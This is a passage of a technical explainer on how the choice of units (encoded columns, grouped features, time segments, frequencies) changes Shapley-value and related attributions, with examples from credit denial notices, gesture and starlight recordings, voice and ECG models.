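If a model takes occupation as several encoded columns, an analyst can get a single score for occupation in two ways. The analyst can score each encoded column and add the scores, as Hwang and colleagues did for race, or treat the original column as one unit, so that all its encoded columns switch together between the person's values and the baseline's.

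The two options can disagree. Suppose an insurer's model gives a discount to non-smokers who exercise. The applicant qualifies, and the baseline is a smoker who doesn't exercise. The output is 1 with the discount and 0 without it, so the scores must add up to 1. A trained model could implement the rule in at least three ways:

| The model gives the discount if the person exercises and... | Exercise | "smoker = no" | "smoker = yes" | Smoking, added up | Smoking, as one unit |
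|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "smoker = no" is 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "smoker = no" is 1 and "smoker = yes" is 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "smoker = no" is 1 or "smoker = yes" is 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

All three models make the same decision about every real person. They differ only on impossible inputs, where someone both smokes and doesn't smoke, or does neither. Yet the total score for the smoking columns ranges from 1/3 to 2/3 across the models, and the score for exercise changes too. When smoking is one unit, the method never tests the models on these impossible inputs, so all three get the same explanation.

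The conditional version of Shapley values, which averages over people who match the known columns, also avoids impossible combinations of the smoking columns. But adding up the columns' scores and scoring smoking as a single unit still give different results. If half of all people smoke and half exercise, independently of each other, the added-up score for smoking is 1/3 and the single-unit score is 3/8. Either smoking column reveals the other, so whichever is added second contributes nothing, and with two smoking columns, exercise is more often added after smoking is known.

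*The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021) shows that the score of a category usually differs from the sum of its columns' scores, partly because Shapley values depend on the number of units. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) proves that treating the encoded columns as one coalition recovers the score the original column would have had. For the baseline version, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up the columns' scores "a common misconception".

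That paper recommends a calculation modelled on the Owen value, which averages only over the orders in which a group's members arrive consecutively. In the third insurance model, this gives exercise 1/2 and each smoking column 1/4. Each column keeps its own score, and the scores in a group add up to the score the group gets when treated as a single unit.

With the baseline version, adding up the columns' scores gives the same result as scoring the category as one feature whenever the model's output is a sum of terms that each involve at most two columns. If the scores are in log-odds, this covers logistic regression without added interaction terms and boosted trees with at most two splits on any path. Deeper trees can combine three or more columns, so the two results may differ.

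Speed is another reason to keep the original columns. An exact Shapley calculation for Adult needs 4,096 sets of columns with the original 12, and about 8 × 10³¹ with the 106 that one-hot encoding produces. *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values* (2020) estimates conditional Shapley values without encoding the categories. In its simulations, the fastest method that needed one-hot encoding took two to five times as long, and such methods were too slow to run with more than four features.

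Engineers who have only the encoded model can still group the columns that represent one category. Jullum and colleagues list this as a use of groupShapley, their method for scoring groups of features. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) extends a fast algorithm for decision trees to groups by replacing all of a group's columns at once, so a correct score for the whole category can be computed quickly for the most common tabular models.

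### Columns that repeat each other

One-hot columns are an extreme case of columns that carry the same information. The Adult dataset also records education twice, as a category and as a number that encodes it. Patel dropped the number because keeping both columns would have split education's score between them and distorted the rankings.

Suppose education adds 6 to a person's prediction and working hours add 4. If someone inserts a copy of the education column and retrains the model, it may split education's effect evenly between the two copies. The predictions would stay the same, but the scores would be 3, 3 and 4, so working hours would rank first.

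If the new model uses only one copy, the baseline version gives that copy 6 and the other 0. The conditional version gives them 3 each, because knowing either copy reveals the other. If the copies are grouped, the pair scores 6 in both versions, as long as education is independent of working hours. Grouping also prevents the method from testing the model on a person with a doctorate in one column and the code for ninth grade in the other.

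Columns that are only strongly correlated, such as salary and savings, are harder to handle. Grouping them avoids many unlikely combinations, but the group's score can hide effects that cancel out. If a high salary adds 5 to the prediction and large debts subtract 5, a group called "finances" may score 0, and a reader will conclude that money didn't matter. In that case, the columns' individual scores are worth reporting next to the group's.

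### Merging racial categories

An analyst also has to decide which categories to keep separate. The American Community Survey data that Hwang and colleagues used has eight categories for race. They started with four groups (White, Black, Asian and Other) and compared this grouping with coarser ones.

In one set of tests on the income data, they kept one racial category, merged the rest and trained a new model. The average score for race fell in every case. When the two categories were White and everyone else, it fell only slightly, but race was the most important feature for far fewer people. When they were Asian and everyone else, the average score and the number of people for whom race came first both fell substantially. Yet among the few people for whom race still came first, its average score was higher than before, which an average over the whole dataset would not show.

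Merging White with Black and Asian with Other brought the score for race close to zero on ACS Public Coverage, the dataset about public health insurance. Hwang and colleagues suspect that being White is a strong signal on its own and that the merger dilutes it. The merged category is also more common, which can lower the score just as a wide age band lowered Ann's.

The paper is unclear about which model these scores describe. One passage says the model stayed fixed in these experiments, while another says it was always trained on the altered column. If the model stayed fixed, it could still treat Black and White people differently while the explanation showed almost no effect of race. If a new model was trained on the altered column, the low score could be correct for the race column, as with the models retrained on age bands. But that model might still use other columns that correlate with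 race, and the score for race wouldn't include their effects.

The merger also reduces the number of race columns from four to two. Hwang and colleagues added up the columns' scores, so part of the fall could come from having fewer columns.

Their fidelity check would not catch any of this. It counts the people whose scores still add up to the original predicted class, and credit can move from race to other columns without changing that total. After the merger, 98% of people passed, which was the lowest figure among the five groupings they tested but would still reassure most auditors.

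### The reasons in a credit denial notice

Lenders in the United States can't choose their units as freely. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards.

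The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives more detail in its official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that it was too short.

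These requirements limit how coarse the units can be. A lender that turns someone down over missed payments has to say so, and citing a credit report is not enough. Very fine units can also hide the main reason. Suppose an applicant's occupation lowers the score by 0.30, spread evenly over 15 encoded columns at 0.02 each, and four other factors lower it by 0.05 each. A program that picks the four largest column scores will list those four factors and omit occupation, even though it lowered the score most.

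The commentary also lets a lender choose between two baselines when comparing an applicant's points for each factor, the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed. For a scorecard that adds up points, the gaps are the applicant's Shapley values against the chosen group, and the main reason can depend on which group that is. Take an applicant with 10 points for length of residence and 20 for payment history. If all applicants average 30 and 35, residence is the main reason, with a gap of 20 against 15. If those who just passed average 18 and 32, payment history is the main reason, with a gap of 12 against 8. The commentary also allows other methods that give substantially similar results, but it doesn't mention SHAP or define what counts as similar for a model that isn't a sum.

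According to JD Supra's *CFS Bites of the Month*, a review of 2025, CFPB examiners found that some auto lenders used models with more than a thousand inputs and had not tested whether their way of selecting reasons produced accurate ones.

Two CFPB circulars had applied the rule to such models. The first, from 2022, covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. In the second, CFPB (2023) told lenders that they could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons didn't match the real ones. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its notice (Federal Register, 2025), it said that it would issue guidance only when that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that the withdrawals were not necessarily final. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026.

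The withdrawal left the regulation itself in place. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date. The main change removed liability for practices that have a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent. The summary in CFPB's *Regulations and policy* mentions no change to the reasons in denial notices.

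*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a new circular on machine-learning models, numbered 2026-03 and dated May 5, 2026. CFPB's *Recent updates* does not list it, and the description closely resembles the withdrawn 2022 circular, so lenders should find the new circular itself before relying on it.

The advocacy group Better Markets has called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI. The group also criticised new guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, for not addressing denials that come without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

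Colorado has chosen a different unit, the data itself. From January 1, 2027, banks there will have to let customers see all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and correct any mistakes in it, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). For a model with a thousand inputs, the list could be very long. It would help an applicant find a wrong entry, but only the short federal notice has to identify which factors mattered most.

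## Gesture and starlight recordings split into time segments

A time series is a list of measurements taken in order. Its parts have no names, unlike a table's columns, which are named even if analysts disagree about splitting or merging them. Nobody has marked where one part of a hand movement ends and the next begins, so anyone explaining a prediction about it has to draw the boundaries.

Many recordings also have several channels, one for each quantity measured. One dataset records people doing the military press, an exercise in which a person lifts a barbell overhead. It tracks the height of both elbows, wrists, shoulders and hips at 161 moments, and a classifier uses these 1,288 values to judge how the person performed the lift. An explanation could score any of four kinds of unit.

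| Unit | Example | Number of units |
|---|---|---|
| One value | The left wrist at moment 80 | 1,288 |
| One moment across all channels | All eight heights at moment 80 | 161 |
| One channel over all time | The left wrist during the whole lift | 8 |
| A segment | The left wrist from moment 61 to moment 80 | Depends on the cuts |

Scores for whole channels show a coach only which body part mattered, and scores for moments show only when. Scores for segments can show both, but only if the recording is cut in sensible places.

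### Why single moments are rarely enough

Neighbouring sensor readings are usually almost the same. Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020) argue in *timeXplain* that a model relying on isolated points and ignoring their neighbours would be badly overfitted, meaning it had learned accidents of its training data. A sound model's prediction should barely change when one reading out of 161 does. Each reading may therefore score close to zero, even in the stretch that decides the prediction.

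Single moments make more sense as features when each one is a separate event. *TimeSHAP* (2020) adapts KernelSHAP to recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. It applies the method to a bank fraud detection model, where each moment is a client's action, such as logging in or transferring money. The method can score events, channels or single values. Scores for whole channels showed that the model relied heavily on the client's age, and the model also raised more false alarms about older clients.

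Even meaningful events can be too numerous to score one by one, so TimeSHAP merges the older ones into a single unit. It splits the sequence into an old part and a recent part, computes a Shapley value for each, and moves the boundary back in time until the old part's score is negligible. This reduced the median sequence length from 138.5 events to 14 and made the scores more stable, lowering their relative deviation from 1.71 to 0.98. But the old events may still matter, because opposite effects can cancel out in a merged unit, as salary and debts did under "finances".

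For sensor data, most methods group consecutive points into segments. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn against using too few or too many. If there are too few, several peaks can fall in one segment and share a score, so nobody can tell which peak mattered. With too many segments, the method can test only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, which makes the scores noisy. They used at most 30 segments per recording, each at least five points long, and tested 1,000 altered versions for each explanation.

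One example comes from GunPoint, a dataset that tracks an actor's hand while the actor either draws a gun or just points. Two classifiers correctly identified the same recording as a gun draw, but for different reasons. One relied mostly on the absence of a dip where the actor lowered their arm, and the other mainly on the draw itself. An absent dip is a property of a whole stretch of the recording, so a score for a single reading could hardly express it. Splitting a recording into time segments assumes that the model relies on patterns in time, so a model that responds to frequencies needs different units.

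### What to put in the gap

A classifier that expects 150 numbers usually can't accept 145, so a method that removes a segment has to fill the gap. The zero baseline fills it with zeros. The average baseline fills each point with the average of the training recordings at that moment. If the hand is at position 5 and the average is 4, the zero baseline creates a sudden drop from 5 to 0 and a jump back, which may affect the model's prediction. The average baseline makes these jumps smaller in this case but doesn't remove them.

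Another option is to replace a segment with its own mean, which flattens its shape but keeps its level. The prediction of a model that depends on the level may then barely change, and the segment will look unimportant. Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz compared several replacement methods in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (2023). Their neural network uses 20 channels of 160 time steps each to predict how long a jet engine will keep working. In a deletion test that tracked how much the prediction error grew, SHAP scored 0.80 with zeros and 0.58 with segment means, while LIME scored 0.84 with zeros and 0.57 with segment means.

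Zero was a sensible choice for these engines because Solís-Martín and colleagues had rescaled every channel to an average of 0. On unscaled data, such as a temperature that never falls below 500, filling with zeros would create readings that no working engine produces. Two explanations with a "zero baseline" can therefore involve very different comparisons.

### Eight ways to cut five kinds of recording

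Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, tested whether it matters where a time series is cut. They compared equal-length segments with segments that seven algorithms chose from the data.

- Binary segmentation keeps splitting the recording at the most significant change.
- Bottom-up segmentation starts with many small pieces and merges neighbours.
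- Information gain segmentation chooses the cuts that reduce entropy, a measure of disorder, the most.
- Greedy Gaussian segmentation looks for pieces that each fit a bell curve well.
- Kernel change point detection transforms the data and looks for shifts in the mean.
- ClaSP trains a classifier to tell the stretches before a possible cut from those after it, and cuts where this works well.
- NNSegment finds the most similar windows elsewhere in the recording for each window, and cuts where neighbouring windows have different matches.

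The datasets ranged from short gestures to long recordings of starlight from NASA's Kepler mission.

| Dataset | What it records | Channels | Points per channel | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint | Hand position while drawing a gun or pointing | 1 | 150 | 2 |
| MilitaryPress | Heights of eight body parts | 8 | 161 | 4 |
| UWAVE | Hand acceleration during gestures | 3 | 315 | 8 |
| EOG | Electrical signals from eye movements | 2 | 1,250 | 12 |
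| KeplerLightCurves | Brightness of a star | 1 | 4,767 | 7 |

Papadeas and colleagues trained four classifiers on each dataset: a random forest, the deep neural network ResNet, QUANT and MiniRocket. QUANT summarises stretches of the recording by their quantiles and feeds these to decision trees. MiniRocket slides many small filters along the recording and measures how often each one gives a positive output. The researchers then estimated Shapley values for the segments with both the zero and the average baseline.

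Papadeas and colleagues used two methods to evaluate the scores. AUC Difference subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, so a good explanation comes close to 1. It fills in missing points with values from the average recording of another class, the one least similar to the predicted class according to the model. InterpretTime replaces the highest-scoring points, and separately the lowest-scoring ones, and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. They ran InterpretTime with four kinds of replacement values, some random and some averages.

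For most pairs of dataset and classifier, the choice of segmentation, baseline or replacement values hardly changed the evaluation results. Papadeas and colleagues therefore recommend segments of equal length, which require no computation and usually did at least as well as the alternatives. They also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method of choosing the cuts. This is plausible, since having too few or too many segments causes problems, but they report no scores for different numbers of segments.

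The result for equal lengths is also easy to explain, because on most of the datasets the algorithms produced segments of nearly equal length, so the experiment compared similar sets of cuts. It shows that these algorithms are seldom worth using, but it is much weaker evidence that a segment matching a real gesture or heartbeat would be no better than an arbitrary one.

### Where the two evaluations disagreed

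The clearest exception was ResNet on the Kepler light curves. There, the ranking of the segmentation methods depended on how InterpretTime filled the gaps it made in the recordings. Binary, information gain and greedy Gaussian segmentation cut these recordings into some very long and some very short pieces. With the zero baseline, all three did worse than the other methods when InterpretTime filled the gaps with random values from a normal distribution fitted to the whole dataset. When it used the overall mean instead, they did better than the others, especially with the average baseline. All the segmentation methods had similar AUC Difference scores.

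MiniRocket was the other exception, and the choice of baseline affected its results. On GunPoint, the average baseline did best on AUC Difference for every segmentation, while zero did best on InterpretTime. On MilitaryPress, the average again did best on AUC Difference, but the best baseline on InterpretTime depended on the replacement values.

Papadeas and colleagues traced the GunPoint disagreement to InterpretTime's assumption that accuracy keeps falling as more of the recording is corrupted. When they corrupted recordings in the order given by the average baseline, accuracy fell slightly and then rose again. InterpretTime's inventors avoid this problem by adding noise to the training data, so the model learns to handle corrupted inputs. Papadeas and colleagues left this step out because it made the classifiers that weren't neural networks less accurate. They suspect that InterpretTime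 is reliable only for neural networks that can be trained this way.

The two methods also treat negative scores differently. Suppose one segment scores −0.5 and another +0.3. AUC Difference ranks points by absolute value, so it removes the −0.5 segment early, which should make the model more confident. InterpretTime ignores that segment because its score is negative.

Papadeas and colleagues prefer the average baseline in the few cases where the choice mattered, arguing that it resembles real data. But AUC Difference also fills gaps with an average recording, which may give the average baseline an advantage. In preliminary tests, a baseline of several random training recordings did slightly better than either but required much more computation.

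### Dividing a segment's score by its length

Both evaluations remove individual points, but SHAP has scored whole segments. The simplest conversion gives each point the full score of its segment. If a segment of 30 points scores 0.6 and another of 5 points scores 0.3, the point scores add up to 19.5, although the two segments together scored only 0.9.

Papadeas and colleagues correct this by dividing each segment's score by its length:

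$$\phi_{\text{point}} = \frac{\phi_{\text{segment}}}{\text{number of points in the segment}}$$

| Segment | Score | Points | Score per point without the correction | Score per point with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.6 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Short | 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

The points now add up to 0.9, and their ranking has reversed. If the effects are additive and evenly spread within each segment, the new order does better in a deletion test. Removing the five points of the short segment lowers the output by 0.3, while removing five points from the long segment lowers it by 0.1.

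The correction improved the evaluation scores in the vast majority of cases. It helped most on EOG and the Kepler light curves, where the segments were most uneven. With equal segments it made almost no difference, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. A comparison without the correction therefore disadvantages methods that produce uneven segments.

But the effect may not be evenly spread. If the long segment's 0.6 comes entirely from a spike three points wide, each of those points should score 0.2, yet the correction gives them 0.02 and ranks them below those in the short segment. The correction also magnifies noise in short segments, so a one-point segment that scores 0.03 by chance would outrank every point in the long one. And the long segment still has the larger total effect, so the segment scores are better for finding which part of the gesture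 mattered most.

### Segments that match learned shapes

In *SHAPEX*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) object that equal segments can split a meaningful pattern or merge unrelated ones. They also point out that general segmentation algorithms look for statistical changes, which may be unrelated to the classification. Their alternative is based on shapelets, short characteristic shapes that help distinguish classes.

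ShapeX first learns a small set of shapelets from training data. Training rewards shapelets that help predict the class, resemble stretches of real recordings and differ from one another. To explain a new recording, ShapeX slides each shapelet along it and marks the points where the match is strong enough. The marked points become segments, and each segment gets a Shapley value. To run faster, ShapeX considers only combinations of segments that are connected in time. It too divides each segment's score by its length to score individual points.

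It replaces a removed segment with a straight line between the segment's two ends. If the ends are at 2 and 8 with three points between them, the line passes through 3.5, 5 and 6.5, which removes a spike without creating a jump at the edges. But a steady rise from 2 to 8 would remain, so the prediction of a model that relied on the rise would hardly change.

Huang and colleagues tested ShapeX on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, in which experts had marked the important parts. They measured how well each method's highest scores matched these marks, where 1 is perfect. ShapeX scored 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the next-best method, TimeX++. On four artificial datasets with known patterns, ShapeX beat the second-best method by 58% on average. It also had the best average result in a masking test on 112 datasets.

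The other methods in those comparisons mostly score individual points, so part of ShapeX's lead could come from using segments of any kind rather than from shapelets in particular. A direct test replaced its shapelet segments with equal segments of several lengths. ShapeX did clearly better with the shapelet segments, but the test covered only two datasets.

The results depend heavily on the choice of shapelets. When Huang and colleagues used shapelets from another method, ShapeFormer, the ECG result fell from 0.72 to 0.47, well below that of TimeX++. Replacing the straight line with zeros lowered the ECG result only to 0.71. Users must also choose the number and length of the shapelets and the threshold for a match, so they still control the granularity.

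Another problem is that ShapeX learns its shapelets from the correct labels, so they reflect what separates the classes in the data, which may differ from what the model uses. The ECG test has the same weakness. A model might recognise an abnormal heartbeat from electrical interference that no cardiologist would mark, and a faithful explanation of that model would do badly on the test.

### Grouping channels before cutting time

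ShapeX works only on recordings with a single channel. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) is based on the idea that evidence often lies in several channels changing together, and that scoring the channels separately splits up this evidence.

1. Measure how strongly each pair of channels depends on each other in the training data, including relationships that aren't straight lines, and group the channels that are closely related.
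2. Within each group, cut the recording where the distribution of values changes by more than chance would explain. Each group gets its own cuts.
3. Treat each segment of each group as one unit, fill removed units with the channels' averages, and estimate the Shapley values by adding units in random orders.

In one example, the model predicts the next day's return on the S&P 500. On April 29, 2022, a day of sharp losses, the unit with the largest score consisted of two moving averages of the index over the latest seven trading days. This unit lowered the predicted return by 0.9 percentage points.

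Kim and Park compared their method, GroupSegment-SHAP, with five others on phone motion data, ECGs, share prices and the load on an electricity transformer. Their deletion test tracked the rise in prediction error, so a larger area under the curve is better. GroupSegment-SHAP came first on all four datasets. On the transformer data, it divided 672 values into about 24 units and scored 26.5, while the next best method scored 24.4. It also did best on artificial data with known answers, but Kim and Park acknowledge that they built the patterns in that data from groups and segments, which may favour their method.

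They also used the transformer data for the comparison most relevant to equal segments. They switched the channel grouping on and off and replaced their cuts with the same number of fixed windows.

| Channels | Cuts where the data change | Fixed windows | Average number of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped | 25.86 | 23.25 | 23.84 |
| Separate | 18.15 | 20.79 | 41.41 |

Splitting where the data change did 2.6 points better than fixed windows when channels were grouped, and 2.6 points worse when they were separate. The result for separate channels agrees with the findings of Papadeas and colleagues, who did not test grouping channels.

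Grouping also reduces the number of units from about 41 to 24, which could by itself make the scores less noisy. But another of Kim and Park's tests suggests that it matters which channels are grouped together, too. On the transformer data, their groups scored 28.3 and separate channels scored 22.1, while the same number of random groups scored only 16.2.

The advantage of the data-driven cuts is less certain. Across different experiments on the transformer data, the full method's score ranges from 25.9 to 28.9, a spread slightly larger than its 2.6-point lead over fixed windows. Some of that spread comes from different settings, but Kim and Park give no margin of error for the comparison, and they ran it on only one dataset.

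When a recording has several related channels, grouping them before splitting it into time segments is therefore worth trying. A single light curve has no channels to group. Equal segments remain a reasonable starting point for it, since the only direct evidence here that shape-based segments work better comes from ShapeX's two datasets. An analyst can repeat the explanation with a few different segment lengths and with the boundaries shifted by half a segment. If a peak scores high each time, the result probably doesn't depend on where the cuts fell.

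## Voice recordings explained by moment or by frequency

Scores for moments or segments can fail to show what a model uses when it responds to rhythm. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026) built a small neural network by hand to distinguish waves of about 1 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) from waves of about 4 Hz. One of its two filters passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz, and the other passes higher ones. The network sets the negative values in each filter's output to zero and averages the result over time, so only one of the two averages is clearly above zero.

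When Kechris and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to this network, the scores over time highlighted moments at regular intervals, but nobody could work out the 2.5 Hz rule from them. The scores over frequency were entirely at 1 Hz for the slow wave and at 4 Hz for the fast one. For a pure wave, the score is $ab/\pi$, where $a$ is the height of the wave and $b$ is how much the filter amplifies it, so the scores for waves of different frequencies show how much the filter amplifies each frequency.

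*Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* (Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi, 2023) had already found that methods scoring individual moments fail systematically when the class depends on a dominant frequency or a trend.

### From moments to frequencies

The Fourier transform rewrites a recording as a sum of waves. Any list of $N$ evenly spaced measurements $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$ is the sum of a constant and waves that complete one cycle over the recording, two cycles, three cycles and so on. The transform calculates how much of each wave the recording contains:

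$$y_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

Here $k$ is the number of cycles, which in a one-second recording is also the frequency in Hz. Each $y_k$ is a complex number, a pair of ordinary numbers that together give the wave's amplitude $r_k$ (its height) and its phase $\varphi_k$ (where in its cycle it starts). For $k = 0$ there is no wave, only the recording's mean. Adding everything up again returns the original measurements exactly:

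$$x_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{N} + \varphi_k\right)$$

The upper half of the list of frequencies mirrors the lower half, so a recording with 8,000 values has only about 4,000 separate frequencies to score.

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, use this to explain a model by frequency without retraining it. They put two steps in front of the model, a transform $T$ and its inverse:

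$$f(x) = f\big(T^{-1}(T(x))\big)$$

The two steps cancel out, so every prediction stays the same. But the frequencies are now a layer between the steps, so an explanation can assign scores to them. Vielhaben and colleagues call this a virtual inspection layer.

They mostly combine it with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the model's output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. It normally ends with a score $R_n$ for each moment. The inspection layer adds one more division, of each moment's score among the waves that add up to $x_n$. Summing a wave's shares over all moments gives its score:

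$$R_k = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{n} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{N} + \varphi_k\right)\frac{R_n}{x_n}$$

(The paper prints the final formula with a minus sign before $\varphi_k$ and without the $1/\sqrt{N}$, but its earlier steps lead to this version.)

The total doesn't change, because at every moment the waves add up to $x_n$:

$$\sum_k R_k = \sum_n \frac{R_n}{x_n}\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{r_k}{\sqrt{N}} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{N} + \varphi_k\right)}_{x_n} = \sum_n R_n$$

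A recording with the four values 3, 2, 1, 2 is the sum of a constant 2 and a wave 1, 0, −1, 0. If a model subtracts the third value from the first, its output is 2. The scores over time are 3, 0, −1, 0, so the first moment seems to matter most and the third seems to count against the prediction. These scores can also be divided between the constant and the wave. The constant supplies 2/3 of the first value and twice the third, so it gets 2/3 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 0. The wave supplies 1/3 of the first value and −1 times the third, so it gets 1/3 × 3 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. The frequency scores show that the model's output depends on the wave and not on the constant level.

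### A test with known frequencies

An analyst can also score a frequency during one part of the recording, such as 200 Hz in the first tenth of a second. The short-time Fourier transform produces these time-frequency units by cutting the recording into windows and transforming each one. Shorter windows locate a sound more precisely in time but less precisely in frequency. A window of a tenth of a second can separate two frequencies only if they are at least about 10 Hz apart.

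Vielhaben and colleagues trained a small network to detect which of four frequencies were present in artificial recordings made of many waves. The network was right more than 99% of the time. They then calculated what share of the positive scores fell on the frequencies that determined the answer.

| Units | Little noise in the recordings | More noise |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies over the whole recording | 0.94 | 0.80 |
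| Frequencies in windows of half the recording | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Frequencies in windows of a quarter | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Frequencies in windows of a tenth | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The waves lasted for the whole recording, so cutting it into windows only blurred the frequencies. Brief sounds would have been a fairer test of time-frequency units. LRP and Integrated Gradients gave the same results here because the network was almost linear.

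### What the voice models listened to

AudioMNIST contains 30,000 recordings of 60 people saying the digits from zero to nine. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network on the raw sound, 8,000 values per recording, to tell whether the speaker was a man or a woman. It was right 92% of the time. In one woman's recording, the scores over time were spread fairly evenly over the loud part, so the researchers could not infer the model's strategy from them. The scores over frequency had peaks between 180 and 200 Hz and at multiples of that frequency.

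A voice has a fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as its pitch, and harmonics at whole-number multiples of that frequency. The fundamental is typically 165 to 255 Hz for women and 85 to 155 Hz for men.

Vielhaben and colleagues trained a second network on the amplitudes of the frequencies instead of the raw sound, and it was right 98% of the time. Although the two networks take different inputs, they can be compared by their scores over frequency, which had an average correlation of only 0.43. The first network used the fundamental and some harmonics, while the second relied mostly on the fundamental. For women, the second network's scores were also high at 18 to 20 Hz, which is too low for a voice and must be noise. Its better accuracy may therefore come partly from something other than voices.

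### Shortcuts in sounds and heartbeats

Vielhaben and colleagues tested whether frequency scores can reveal a shortcut. They trained a network to recognise spoken digits, adding pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, only to recordings of the word "zero". The network learned the shortcut. When they added the noise to other digits, it classified 98% of the recordings as zeros.

The frequency scores for a spoken zero were concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was. In the scores over time, the silence before and after the word also scored high, which it didn't in a network trained without the noise. A careful reader might have noticed this clue, but wouldn't have learned from it that the cause was low-frequency noise. Vielhaben and colleagues' claim that such a shortcut can only be found from the frequency scores is therefore slightly too strong.

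Nothing was planted in the second case, a network that sorts heartbeats into five types. Cardiologists look at the shape of a beat, especially its main spike. For one normal beat, the scores over time were highest at that spike, so the network seemed to be working as it should. But a large part of the total frequency score was at $k = 0$, the mean of the recording. Across the test data, the mean had the highest score for 44.3% of all beats and for a larger share of normal ones.

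The mean describes a whole recording rather than any one moment, much as a sepia tone covers a whole photograph. *Explanation Space* (2024) also gives the example of a model's reliance on the mean, which is hard to see over time but easy to see in the first frequency unit.

The heartbeat evidence is weaker because it relies on the scores alone, whereas in the noise experiment the researchers confirmed the shortcut by changing the recordings. They could have checked directly by shifting whole heartbeat recordings up or down and rerunning the network. The mean may also carry real medical information. Each recording contains one beat padded to 1.5 seconds, so if the padding is zeros, the beat's length affects the recording's mean.

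### Time, frequency or both for spoken digits

Vielhaben and colleagues compared the three kinds of unit on a network that recognises spoken digits. In their insertion test, which started from silence, a larger area under the curve is better. They also used entropy to measure how spread out the scores were. Entropy is low when a few units get most of the credit.

| Units | LRP, insertion area | Integrated Gradients, insertion area | LRP, entropy |
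|---|---|---|---|
| Moments | 0.73 | 0.34 | 6.69 |
| Frequencies | 0.66 | 0.60 | 6.00 |
| Time-frequency | 0.69 | 0.67 | 7.26 |

On the insertion test, moments are the best unit for LRP and the worst for Integrated Gradients. Vielhaben and colleagues warn against comparing areas under the insertion curve across units, because sounds with missing moments and sounds with missing frequencies are unnatural in different ways.

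They put more weight on entropy, which ranks frequencies as the most informative. But entropy depends on the number of units. There are half as many frequencies as moments, and when evidence is spread evenly, halving the number of units lowers the entropy by 0.69, which is the difference between 6.69 and 6.00. The table therefore doesn't show that this network's evidence is more concentrated in frequency than in time.

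*FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) removes random sets of frequencies, runs the model on what is left, and scores each frequency by the model's average output when that frequency was present. The method doesn't need the model's gradients, but it took 10,000 runs for each voice recording. In the paper's deletion test, a smaller area under the curve means a better explanation.

| Task | Moments | Frequencies | Time-frequency |
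|---|---|---|---|
| Which digit | 0.207 | 0.119 | 0.076 |
| Man or woman | 0.266 | 0.226 | 0.230 |

Time-frequency units did best for recognizing digits, where the order of the sounds matters. Plain frequencies were slightly better for identifying the speaker's sex, as one would expect if the network mainly uses the fundamental frequency. The warning about unnatural sounds applies here too, but the results fit what the two tasks require.

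FreqRISE was also less affected by noise. On artificial recordings like those of Vielhaben and colleagues, it placed all the relevant frequencies at the top of the ranking whether the training data had little noise or more. LRP and Integrated Gradients both placed 99% of them there when there was little noise, but only 64% and 52% when there was more.

### Integrated Gradients in other domains

Kechris and colleagues developed Cross-domain Integrated Gradients, which extends Integrated Gradients to any differentiable transform with a differentiable inverse. The method follows a straight line from the transformed baseline $\hat z$ to the transformed recording $z$, rather than from the baseline recording to the real one. It converts each point along that line back into a recording that the model can process.

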